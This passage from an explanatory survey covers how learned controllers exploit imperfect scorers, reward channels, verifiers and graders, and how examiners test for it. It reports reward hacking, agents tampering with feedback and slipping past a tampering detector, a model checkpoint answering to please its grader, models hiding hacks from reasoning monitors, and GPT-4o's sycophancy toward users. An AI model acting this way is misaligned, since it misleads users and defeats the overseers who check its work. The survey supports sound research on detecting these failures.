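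The proof that the rule cannot choose a worse-than-average set of plans requires that $\hat\rho$ not exceed the true correlation at that state. With 100 pairs, an estimate near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so it will often be too high. Replacing $c$ with the lower end of its confidence interval reduces this risk but also reduces the gain. The rule still worked well when the simulator ranked the pairs, with a loss at the worst state of at most 0.22 standard deviations in 12 of the 13 settings.

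### Which fixes helped

Bakshi and Bose compared this calibrated rule with several other remedies at hard search. The brackets give the number of successful runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, 300 human | Plate, 500 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Standard hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
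| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Straight-line weights, mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
| Optimistic cross-entropy search | 423 | 195 | 260 (2/10) | 129 (0/10) | 68 (0/10) |

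The cautious ensemble scores each plan by the mean of five scorers minus their standard deviation. With synthetic labels, it fixed the drawer planner's failure, where the arm had reached unfamiliar states and the scorers disagreed. It helped little on the plate task or with human labels, where the scorers mostly agreed on wrong scores.

Only the calibrated rule succeeded in every arm run, largely because it searched less. With human labels, all five of its calibration sets gave a correlation of zero or below, so it never searched. It scored slightly worse than the no-search planner on the plate and on the drawer with synthetic labels, and it missed some of the available gain on the window task. It never beat the cloned policy on the arm, and Hopper was the only task in the table where it did. The results therefore support using a scorer's quality on proposals to decide when a planner should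 limit its search more strongly than they support using a weak scorer to improve a good controller.

The worst arm results came from the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly keeps the best-scored plans and samples new ones around them. Bakshi and Bose adapted it from *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), whose planner adds a bonus for uncertainty to find informative behaviour while it collects labels. *UBP2* hands control to a learned policy once the label budget runs out, so this test used the approach outside its intended role. Removing the bonus did not prevent the collapse. With a perfect scorer, the same method was the strongest optimiser they tried, so the better search algorithm produced worse results once the score was wrong.

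For the results in the table, the simulator ranked the calibration pairs, but a deployed robot would need a person to rank them. Bakshi and Bose tried this on the drawer planner with human labels. When the person who had labelled the training clips also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied on the scorer, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, with a mean return of 574. With the other person's rankings, the planner barely searched, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs, with a mean return of 845.

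If the scorer learned a mistake from its labeller, that mistake will look like agreement when the same labeller checks the scorer. Independent mistakes lower the agreement and make the rule more cautious. But both people also called about 70% of the pairs ties, leaving roughly 30 to count. These were the easiest pairs, so the scorer looks better than it is. Correcting for the ties raised the first person's result to 822, with the drawer open in all 10 runs. The gap between the two people could also be partly chance, because each had only one calibration set and few decided pairs. Using a different judge is sensible, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much it helps.

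Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any change to the search. Bakshi and Bose used 250 of their 500 synthetic labels on recorded clips, trained a scorer, and ran the planner with it. They then used the other 250 on episodes from those runs. With these labels, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. The cautious ensemble scored 975 and opened the drawer every time. That score beats the cloned policy and matches the result from 2,000 labels on recorded clips.

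The idea follows *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, in which El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) asked for comparisons between the current learned controller and one from a pool of earlier controllers. They started both from the same state, since a person may otherwise prefer a run only because it began closer to the goal. Bakshi and Bose tested relabelling only on the drawer and only with a program as the labeller. It might help less when the labeller is a person who cannot order close pairs.

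### How far the result carries

Exact physics and direct access to the simulator's state are unrealistic, so Bakshi and Bose tested the planner without each in turn. When the planner predicted movements with a learned model, searching harder with the learned scorer still lowered the return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. The perfect scorer still beat the cloned policy on both tasks. A scorer given only camera images had nearly the same held-out accuracy as the original, 87%, but hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

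Search can also exploit the learned model. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) gave planners a goal image and a released model that predicts future image features. On one navigation task, the share of plans that reached the goal peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. As with the window task, harder search did not always hurt. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost at least 14% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost 8% or less.

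A simpler search gave the same result as MPPI. Bakshi and Bose used a verifier to pick the best of several noisy versions of the cloned policy's next action. With 500 synthetic labels, picking from 16 versions scored lower on the drawer than executing one noisy version at random (530 against 755). With 2,000 labels, picking helped at every number of versions tested.

All of their experiments ran in simulation, with small networks as scorers. Luo and colleagues tested their own policies on a physical arm, where those trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's record of success. That result supports the general concern, but it comes from trained policies and a much larger scorer rather than from this planner.

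Most of Bakshi and Bose's results each rest on ten runs, usually from five scorers and two starting positions. This is enough to establish the largest differences, such as the drawer never opening in 20 runs, but not to rank fixes that differ by 50 points. The human labels came from the two researchers themselves and covered two tasks. The 20 failed drawer runs all used one person's 300 answers, so while they are strong evidence about that set of labels, they are weak evidence about how often other people's labels would fail in the same way.

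## Testing whether the controller follows the labels or the task

Labels can go wrong because a labeller makes mistakes, like those the drawer scorer may have copied, or because an automatic checker passes a wrong answer. A controller can also learn what its grader tends to like, or interfere with the grading itself. In each case, some labels don't match the task, and an examiner has to find out whether the controller follows the labels or the task where they differ.

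Ordinary test cases, where the labels and the task agree, can't show which one the controller follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and while the coin stayed there, it scored the same as if it had learned to seek the coin. Training on random labels shows whether the content of the labels mattered, but here the examiner needs cases where the labels and the task disagree, and some knowledge of the task obtained independently of the labels.

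### A label channel that can be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe the problem with a simple model. Every state $s$ of the world has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. It sees

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is a corruption function that can differ between states. One of their examples is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. There, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it may leave the reward unchanged. The model also covers a boat-racing agent that scored points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In that case the fault lay in the scoring rule, and no sensor had failed.

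Random noise averages out over repeated readings, but these errors do not, because the robot gets a reading of 1 every time it returns to the shower.

Everitt and colleagues judge a learner by its *regret*, how much less true reward it earns than a controller that knows which world it is in. They prove that if every corruption function is possible, no learner can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and the corruption function reverses the change, so the learner reads the same numbers and acts the same way in both. If it averages 0.9 of true reward per step in one world, it averages 0.1 in the other. The robot therefore can't tell from its readings alone whether the high ones in the shower or the ones for baking cakes are faulty.

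The problem remains hard even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that high rewards are plentiful, and that the controller can reach any state and stay there. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, a Bayesian learner that uses the readings only as evidence about the true reward can still have an average regret per step of $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 for 100 states. After exploring every state, the learner settles on the one whose reading looks most promising, but in one of the worlds that fit its readings, that state is corrupt and has almost no true reward.

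### Which extra data help

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the controller reads a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to check an inflated reading against. Everitt and colleagues show that being able to learn about a state from elsewhere as well makes a large difference.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and at most one of them corrupts the readings taken there. A learner that reads 0 in A and 1 in B can rule out only one possibility, that the true rewards are 1 and 0, because both readings would then be wrong. Three possibilities remain. Now suppose it can read both rewards from either state, and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time. Any other answer would require both states to be corrupt, so the true rewards must be 0 and 1. (If the two sets of readings had disagreed, the learner would have needed a third place to read from.)

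A learner can recover every true reward if at most $q$ states are corrupt and it can read each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $2q + 1$ readings, at most $q$ are wrong, so the majority is right.

Sources of data differ in how well they meet this condition, and using several together is safest. A controller that watches an expert act learns mainly about states a few steps away, so it may get too few independent readings. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which such a controller misperceives the expert in one state and then stays there for good. Stories and other written descriptions do better, because a controller can come across them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Careful human evaluation also does well if it happens somewhere safe, such as the laboratory, where people can ask about a situation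 the controller met elsewhere.

These results assume that corruption depends on where the controller is when it gets the reading. That assumption suits a faulty sensor better than a mistaken rater, and Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. A majority vote doesn't help if every rater has the same blocked view of the drawer, so the number of raters matters less than whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

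### Rating one action while taking another

Sometimes the controller's own actions corrupt its labels. An assistant that learns from satisfaction ratings, for instance, might make its user easier to satisfy. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a training method for such cases. A supervisor rates actions by their overall desirability, including their long-term consequences. The controller can therefore choose whichever action has the highest approval now, without planning for later ratings. Each training step goes as follows:

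1. The controller observes the current state, $s$.
2. It draws two actions independently from its own policy, an action $a$ to take and an action $k$ to ask about.
3. It takes $a$, which may tamper with the label channel.
4. The supervisor rates $k$, and the rating reaches the controller through that channel.
5. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating, and leaves $a$ alone.

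Ordinary training on approval uses the same action for $a$ and $k$. Suppose a controller splits its time equally between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating is given. If each rating is for the action taken, working receives 1 and tampering receives 10, so training favours tampering. If $a$ and $k$ are drawn independently, half of all ratings gain 10 points, whichever action is rated. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so working keeps its 1-point lead.

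Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the honest rating, $c$ for the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi(k \mid s)$ for the probability of choosing $k$. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

The second term splits into a product because $c$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to one. The remaining term is the update that an untampered channel would give. The method removes the bias but leaves the noise. In the example, each rating moves by 0 or 10 at random, so finding a difference of 1 takes many ratings.

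The cancellation fails if tampering changes some ratings more than others. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Working then gets an average rating of 1 and tampering gets 5, so training favours tampering again. This sort of error would occur if the controller persuaded its supervisor to like one kind of action. Decoupling therefore protects better against a controller that interferes with a rating display than against one that changes its supervisor's mind.

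Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. In the main task, each small apple is worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

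| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, bypassing the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

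The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The approval methods form two matched pairs. The methods in each pair differ in whether the agent asks about the action it took, and decoupling the question from that action cut tampering by more than half in both pairs. But most of the fall from 78% came from replacing rewards with approval and ignoring future ratings. Agents with ordinary approval tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but didn't seek blocks out.

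The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on the true reward, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. Each result is an average over only two training seeds. Two seeds are enough to support the gap between 78% and 6%, but the two policy-gradient returns are too close to rank.

The detector caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But when Uesato and colleagues then trained an agent with the detector's output as a penalty, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. MacDermott's argument for holding a test back from training predicts this kind of result.

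An examiner can also use decoupling as a test by training two copies of a controller from the same starting point, one on ratings of the actions it takes and the other on ratings of independently drawn actions. If the two copies differ more than repeated runs of the same method do, the controller's actions are probably affecting its labels. Even if they don't, the supervisor may still have changed their mind about particular actions.

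### When a checker accepts wrong answers

An automatic checker can't be persuaded, but its checks may be incomplete. A program can pass all the available tests and still fail on inputs they don't cover. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens when such a checker, or verifier, supplies the reward for training a language model. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

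Training can shift the balance between correct answers and hacks even when both earn the same reward. In the simplest example, a model chooses between one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. The ratio of the hack's probability to the correct answer's grows whenever the hack is already more common. If the model starts by giving the correct answer 20% of the time, the hack 30% and the rejected answer 50%, both accepted answers become more common at first, but the hack's share grows about twice as fast. The correct answer peaks at about 28%, when the hack has reached about 57% and the rejected answer has fallen to about 15%. After that, the hack grows partly at the expense of the correct answer, while the reward continues to rise.

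Moya and colleagues prove that if a correction to training uses only the training record, it can't be guaranteed to make hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. This holds even if the record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, the model's parameters, and anything computed from them.

The proof swaps the correct answers with the hacks. Suppose a model has to infer a rule from labelled examples, and the verifier checks only whether its answer labels those examples correctly. Some answers state a general rule and others simply list the labels, and the verifier accepts both. Now compare two worlds:

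1. In one world, the rules are correct and the lists are hacks. In the other, the lists are correct and the rules are hacks.
2. Training starts from the same model in both, with the same random choices. The first prompt, answer and verdict are therefore the same, and so is the first update. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two records are identical.
3. A correction that depends only on the record must also be identical, and the model changes in the same way in both worlds.
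4. In the first world, the correction has to make lists rarer without making rules rarer. In the second, it has to make rules rarer without making lists rarer. It can't do both.

This argument is close to the mirror-image proof of Everitt and colleagues, except that it swaps only answers that the verifier accepts. Choosing the correction at random doesn't help, because the random choices carry no information about which world is real. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help either, because they would be the same in both worlds.

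The result rules out a guarantee that holds for every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong, but it doesn't show that a monitor will fail on a particular task. Anyone who has read the task knows that it asks for a rule and can dismiss the second world as absurd, but that knowledge comes from outside the training record.

A KL penalty doesn't use such knowledge, so the same limit applies to it. It does restrict how much the hack rate can change. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference controller, the two controllers' hack probabilities can differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This bound is 10 percentage points when $K = 0.02$, but it reaches 100 points when $K = 2$ and no longer restricts the hack rate.

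### What audits add

Moya and colleagues get the missing information from *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Each audit rules out every world inconsistent with its result. Their method computes the change to the model that would most quickly reduce the audited hacks, then removes the part that would speed up or slow down the growth in accepted answers. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so the remaining correction increases correct answers by as much as it reduces hacks. The correction must still be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards hacks.

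The developer doesn't need to audit every answer. If they audit each accepted answer with probability one quarter and count each hack found four times, the estimated correction is right on average. This gives a noisier estimate than auditing every accepted answer would, and the noise increases as audits get rarer.

The test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, which had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it produced a hack, meaning a wrong answer that passed the verifier. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, and then had 20 rounds of reinforcement learning.

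| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | 2.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With the verifier's reward alone, 99.4% of the answers passed, so the same verifier was compatible with both almost complete failure and almost complete success. However, Moya and colleagues planted the exploit themselves, and their audits were always right. Human auditors make mistakes, and hacks in real tasks are more varied, so auditing a quarter of the answers may not be enough elsewhere.

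Detecting hacks takes far fewer audits than correcting them. In this experiment, auditing a single accepted answer from the model trained on the verifier alone would have exposed a hack about 98% of the time. When hacks are rarer, finding no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen accepted answers gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of accepted answers are wrong. The sample has to come from the current controller's accepted answers, because the share of wrong answers changes during training.

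### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

An audit can show that an answer is wrong without showing why the controller gave it. A coding model may skip difficult tests because training left it with that habit, or because it has inferred what the grader rewards. In the second case, its behaviour could change if it expected a different grader, or none. Højmark and colleagues call this second tendency *reward-seeking* and define it as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

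In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains a block of metadata, seemingly left there by accident, describing a grader that rewards even numbers. A late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such prompts can reveal reward-seeking but don't measure it reliably, because a model may distrust the prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through further training. They write documents in the style of academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treat a particular claim as true, then fine-tune the model on them.

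Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over ordinary for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. It may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or simply have seen the word many times. To separate these explanations, the documents also describe another authority with the opposite preference. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and the other authority wants loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the measure is

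$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_1 - \text{rate}_2$$

where $\text{rate}_1$ is how often the first copy uses comprehensions instead of loops, and $\text{rate}_2$ is how often the second does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that obeys the other authority has a negative gap. Merely mentioning comprehensions can't produce a gap, because both copies read about them.

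The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a less prominent control, an invented EU regulation. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Across three coding-style features, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

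The next experiments replaced coding style with honesty. The documents now implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. In both tests, the model's belief about what the grader rewarded had little effect on the early checkpoint's behavior and a large effect on the late one's. A good honesty score for the late checkpoint would therefore be weak evidence that it would stay honest under a grader that rewarded something else.

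To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to exploit their rewards. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On a set of short Python tasks, the gaps for each version favoured the authority it had learned to please.

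The unmodified model had a gap of 33 points, which an examiner without a comparison model might mistake for a sign that training had gone wrong. The method is therefore better suited to comparing checkpoints of one model than to declaring a single model a reward-seeker.

Comparisons between checkpoints can mislead because a later checkpoint may simply learn more from the documents. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't completely rule this out, because a model that gave users and leadership equal weight would show no gap between them however well it had learned the documents. An examiner should therefore also ask each copy what the grader and the other authority prefer, and compare checkpoints that learned this equally well.

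Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking, as Højmark and colleagues stress. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit may have a small gap and still be exploiting its reward, and a reward-seeker may behave perfectly as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. Measuring the gap therefore can't replace auditing what the controller does.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut. Readers know things about the task that a verifier's verdict doesn't contain, so reading the reasoning is an easy way to get the outside information that Moya and colleagues show is necessary. It helps only while the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and training can make the reasoning stop reflecting it.

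Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and compare the beginning of that run with its end:

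| Measure | Change from beginning to end |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that hacking had increased, even though open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who watched only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was going away.

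The 61% drop is in how often certain terms appeared, and the number of openly mentioned hacks probably fell much less. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the associated features did, 100 hacks would have become 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, or by a tenth. The model may have kept mentioning many of its hacks, but in fewer or milder words.

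Reasoning may change during training for reasons other than the penalty, so comparing the beginning and end of one run can't show that the penalty was responsible. Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Each condition had only one small run, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size. Google cites this case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

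Anthropic has made the same mistake several times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood argues that these incidents make current models harder to judge, because people may miss ways in which a model games its training, or may see bad behaviour and wrongly think it was unintended. It adds that the incidents weakened Anthropic's risk report less than they would have weakened a safety case built on written reasoning, because the report's claims didn't rely much on that reasoning.

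Before relying on written reasoning, an examiner should check whether any reward or penalty during training depended on it. The training code is better evidence than the developer's intentions, because these penalties were accidental. The examiner can also identify hacks from the solutions alone, for example with hidden tests, and then count how many the reasoning mentions. If the share of unmentioned hacks rises, that would be a reason to stop trusting the reasoning, even if it looked cleaner than before. The examiner may also need to check how earlier models were trained, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next, and Redwood warns that the new model could then inherit some of the concealment.

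## Checking a controller already in use

An examiner has fewer tools once a controller is in use. There is no perfect scorer for a social-media feed or a chat assistant, and an examiner can't rerun past events with a different controller. The controller also changes the data that people later use to judge it. A feed that shows more angry posts may get more angry replies, which its developers then use to train the next version.

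### Baselines that still work

Some of the matched baselines can also be used on live traffic. One is a *randomly held-out group* of users who don't get the new controller. Both groups experience the same news, holidays and outages, so these can't explain a difference between them. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) describes a years-long experiment in which nearly two million Twitter users didn't get the platform's recommender. Such comparisons are weakest where the two groups affect each other. Held-out users still read posts by people who have learned what the recommender rewards, and a traffic light on the old program still receives queues from lights on the new one. In these cases, a developer can hold out whole towns or switch the entire network between controllers on randomly chosen days.

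The *previous version* is easy to keep, since a rollback needs it anyway, but comparing against it shows only the effect of the latest change. If ten updates each lower the target by half a point, and each test can detect only losses of two points or more, every update will probably pass and the controller will end up five points worse. Leaving a small share of users on a much older version guards against this. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) notes that when developers rent a model from another company, the provider can change the model's behaviour without changing its name, so the old version may no longer behave as it did.

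A *simple fixed rule*, such as showing the newest posts first, doesn't learn from the logs, so it can't learn to exploit the proxy. A learned controller may also not outperform it. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a *router*, a controller that decides which language model answers each query. On 2,500 fresh questions, the router's choices produced correct answers 96.28% of the time, compared with 96.32% for picking models at random at the same cost.

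Finally, a developer can set aside a *reserved stream*, a small random share of live cases that never enters training, and measure the target on it without using the proxy. New cases keep arriving, so the stream reflects what users ask now and stays informative longer than a fixed test set. The sample must be random to show how often users encounter failures. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI warns that error rates on its new mental-health tests don't represent average traffic, because it built the tests around cases its models handled badly. Such tests are still useful for comparing two versions.

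### Twitter's ranked feed against a chronological one

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting how each user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. Engagement was the proxy, and one plausible target is what users say they want to see. Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people also preferred the tweets the ranked feed showed them.

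The researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed without displaying them, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all these tweets, shown in random order. Because the same person judged both feeds, differences between people largely cancel out, as differences between seeds do when runs are paired by seed.

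| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | 0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | 0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
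| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than those selected by a fixed rule, chronological order, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. If ratings were normally distributed, the overall difference of 0.06 would mean that a random ranked tweet was rated above a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be 45%. The extra engagement therefore came with very little extra satisfaction. The audit compared only one level of optimisation pressure with none, so it can't show whether users would have preferred a ranking less strongly optimised for engagement.

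Users' stated preferences are also a proxy if the target is, for instance, healthy public debate. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally read a feed.

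### After the ranking is switched off

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because it includes posts from accounts that users discovered through the ranked feed and then followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of lasting effect in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, around the time Twitter became X, they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

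Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had previously used the ranked feed, switching it off had no comparable effect on their views. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. People had chosen their original feeds, so differences between the two groups may also explain part of the asymmetry.

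An examiner who only switched the ranking off for a random sample would have found no political effect and might have concluded that the ranking never had one. Measuring lasting effects requires a held-out group of people who have never used the controller, such as new users whom the developer assigns to it when they sign up.

Users' reactions can also feed back into the ranking. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 X users with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the ranking amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with users' own. This may be because people reply to posts they object to, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted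 like. Arguing with a post could then bring more posts of the same kind. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop causally.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

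The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account includes an experiment that tests the changes separately, so the thumbs ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

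Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

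Trials of this kind compare a new version with an old one, so OpenAI already had a baseline, but it lacked an independent measure of the target. It judged its trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the thumbs ratings were now also part of the training reward. Someone who enjoys flattery will reward it in training and again in the trial. The results were therefore reasonable evidence that users liked the answers but poor evidence that the answers were good for them.

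The missing comparison would have tested both versions on the same held-out conversations, including some in which the user had a bad plan or a false belief. Judges who didn't know which version wrote each answer could then have counted how often each one wrongly agreed. A third version, identical to the new one except trained without the thumbs reward, would have shown how much that reward contributed. Keeping some users on the old version for several weeks could have revealed slower effects, such as growing reliance on the model's approval.

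OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Neither account mentions a threshold fixed beforehand, so the decision seems to have rested on people's judgement. The response was quick enough for a conspicuous fault, but a subtler one might have lasted much longer. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches when there are qualitative warnings, even if user trials look good.

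A few months later, OpenAI came closer to making the missing comparison. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paid users. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score, so these figures may overstate the improvement if the same scorer judged the tests.

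### When a controller decides how much to compute

GPT-5 launched with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each query. OpenAI trained it continuously on live signals, including when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. Such a controller saves money by giving easy queries less computation. Its choices can also affect which queries arrive next. A toy model, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates how this could go wrong but isn't evidence that it does.

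Suppose a service receives 100,000 queries per round, of which 1,000 are high-stakes at the start. Low-compute processing fails on 30% of high-stakes queries and high-compute processing on 5%. For easy queries, the rates are 2% and 1%. The controller's score is the share of correct answers minus 0.05 times the share of queries that get high-compute processing. The controller can't reliably tell high-stakes queries from easy ones, so when it uses low-compute processing for more easy queries, it also does so for more high-stakes ones.

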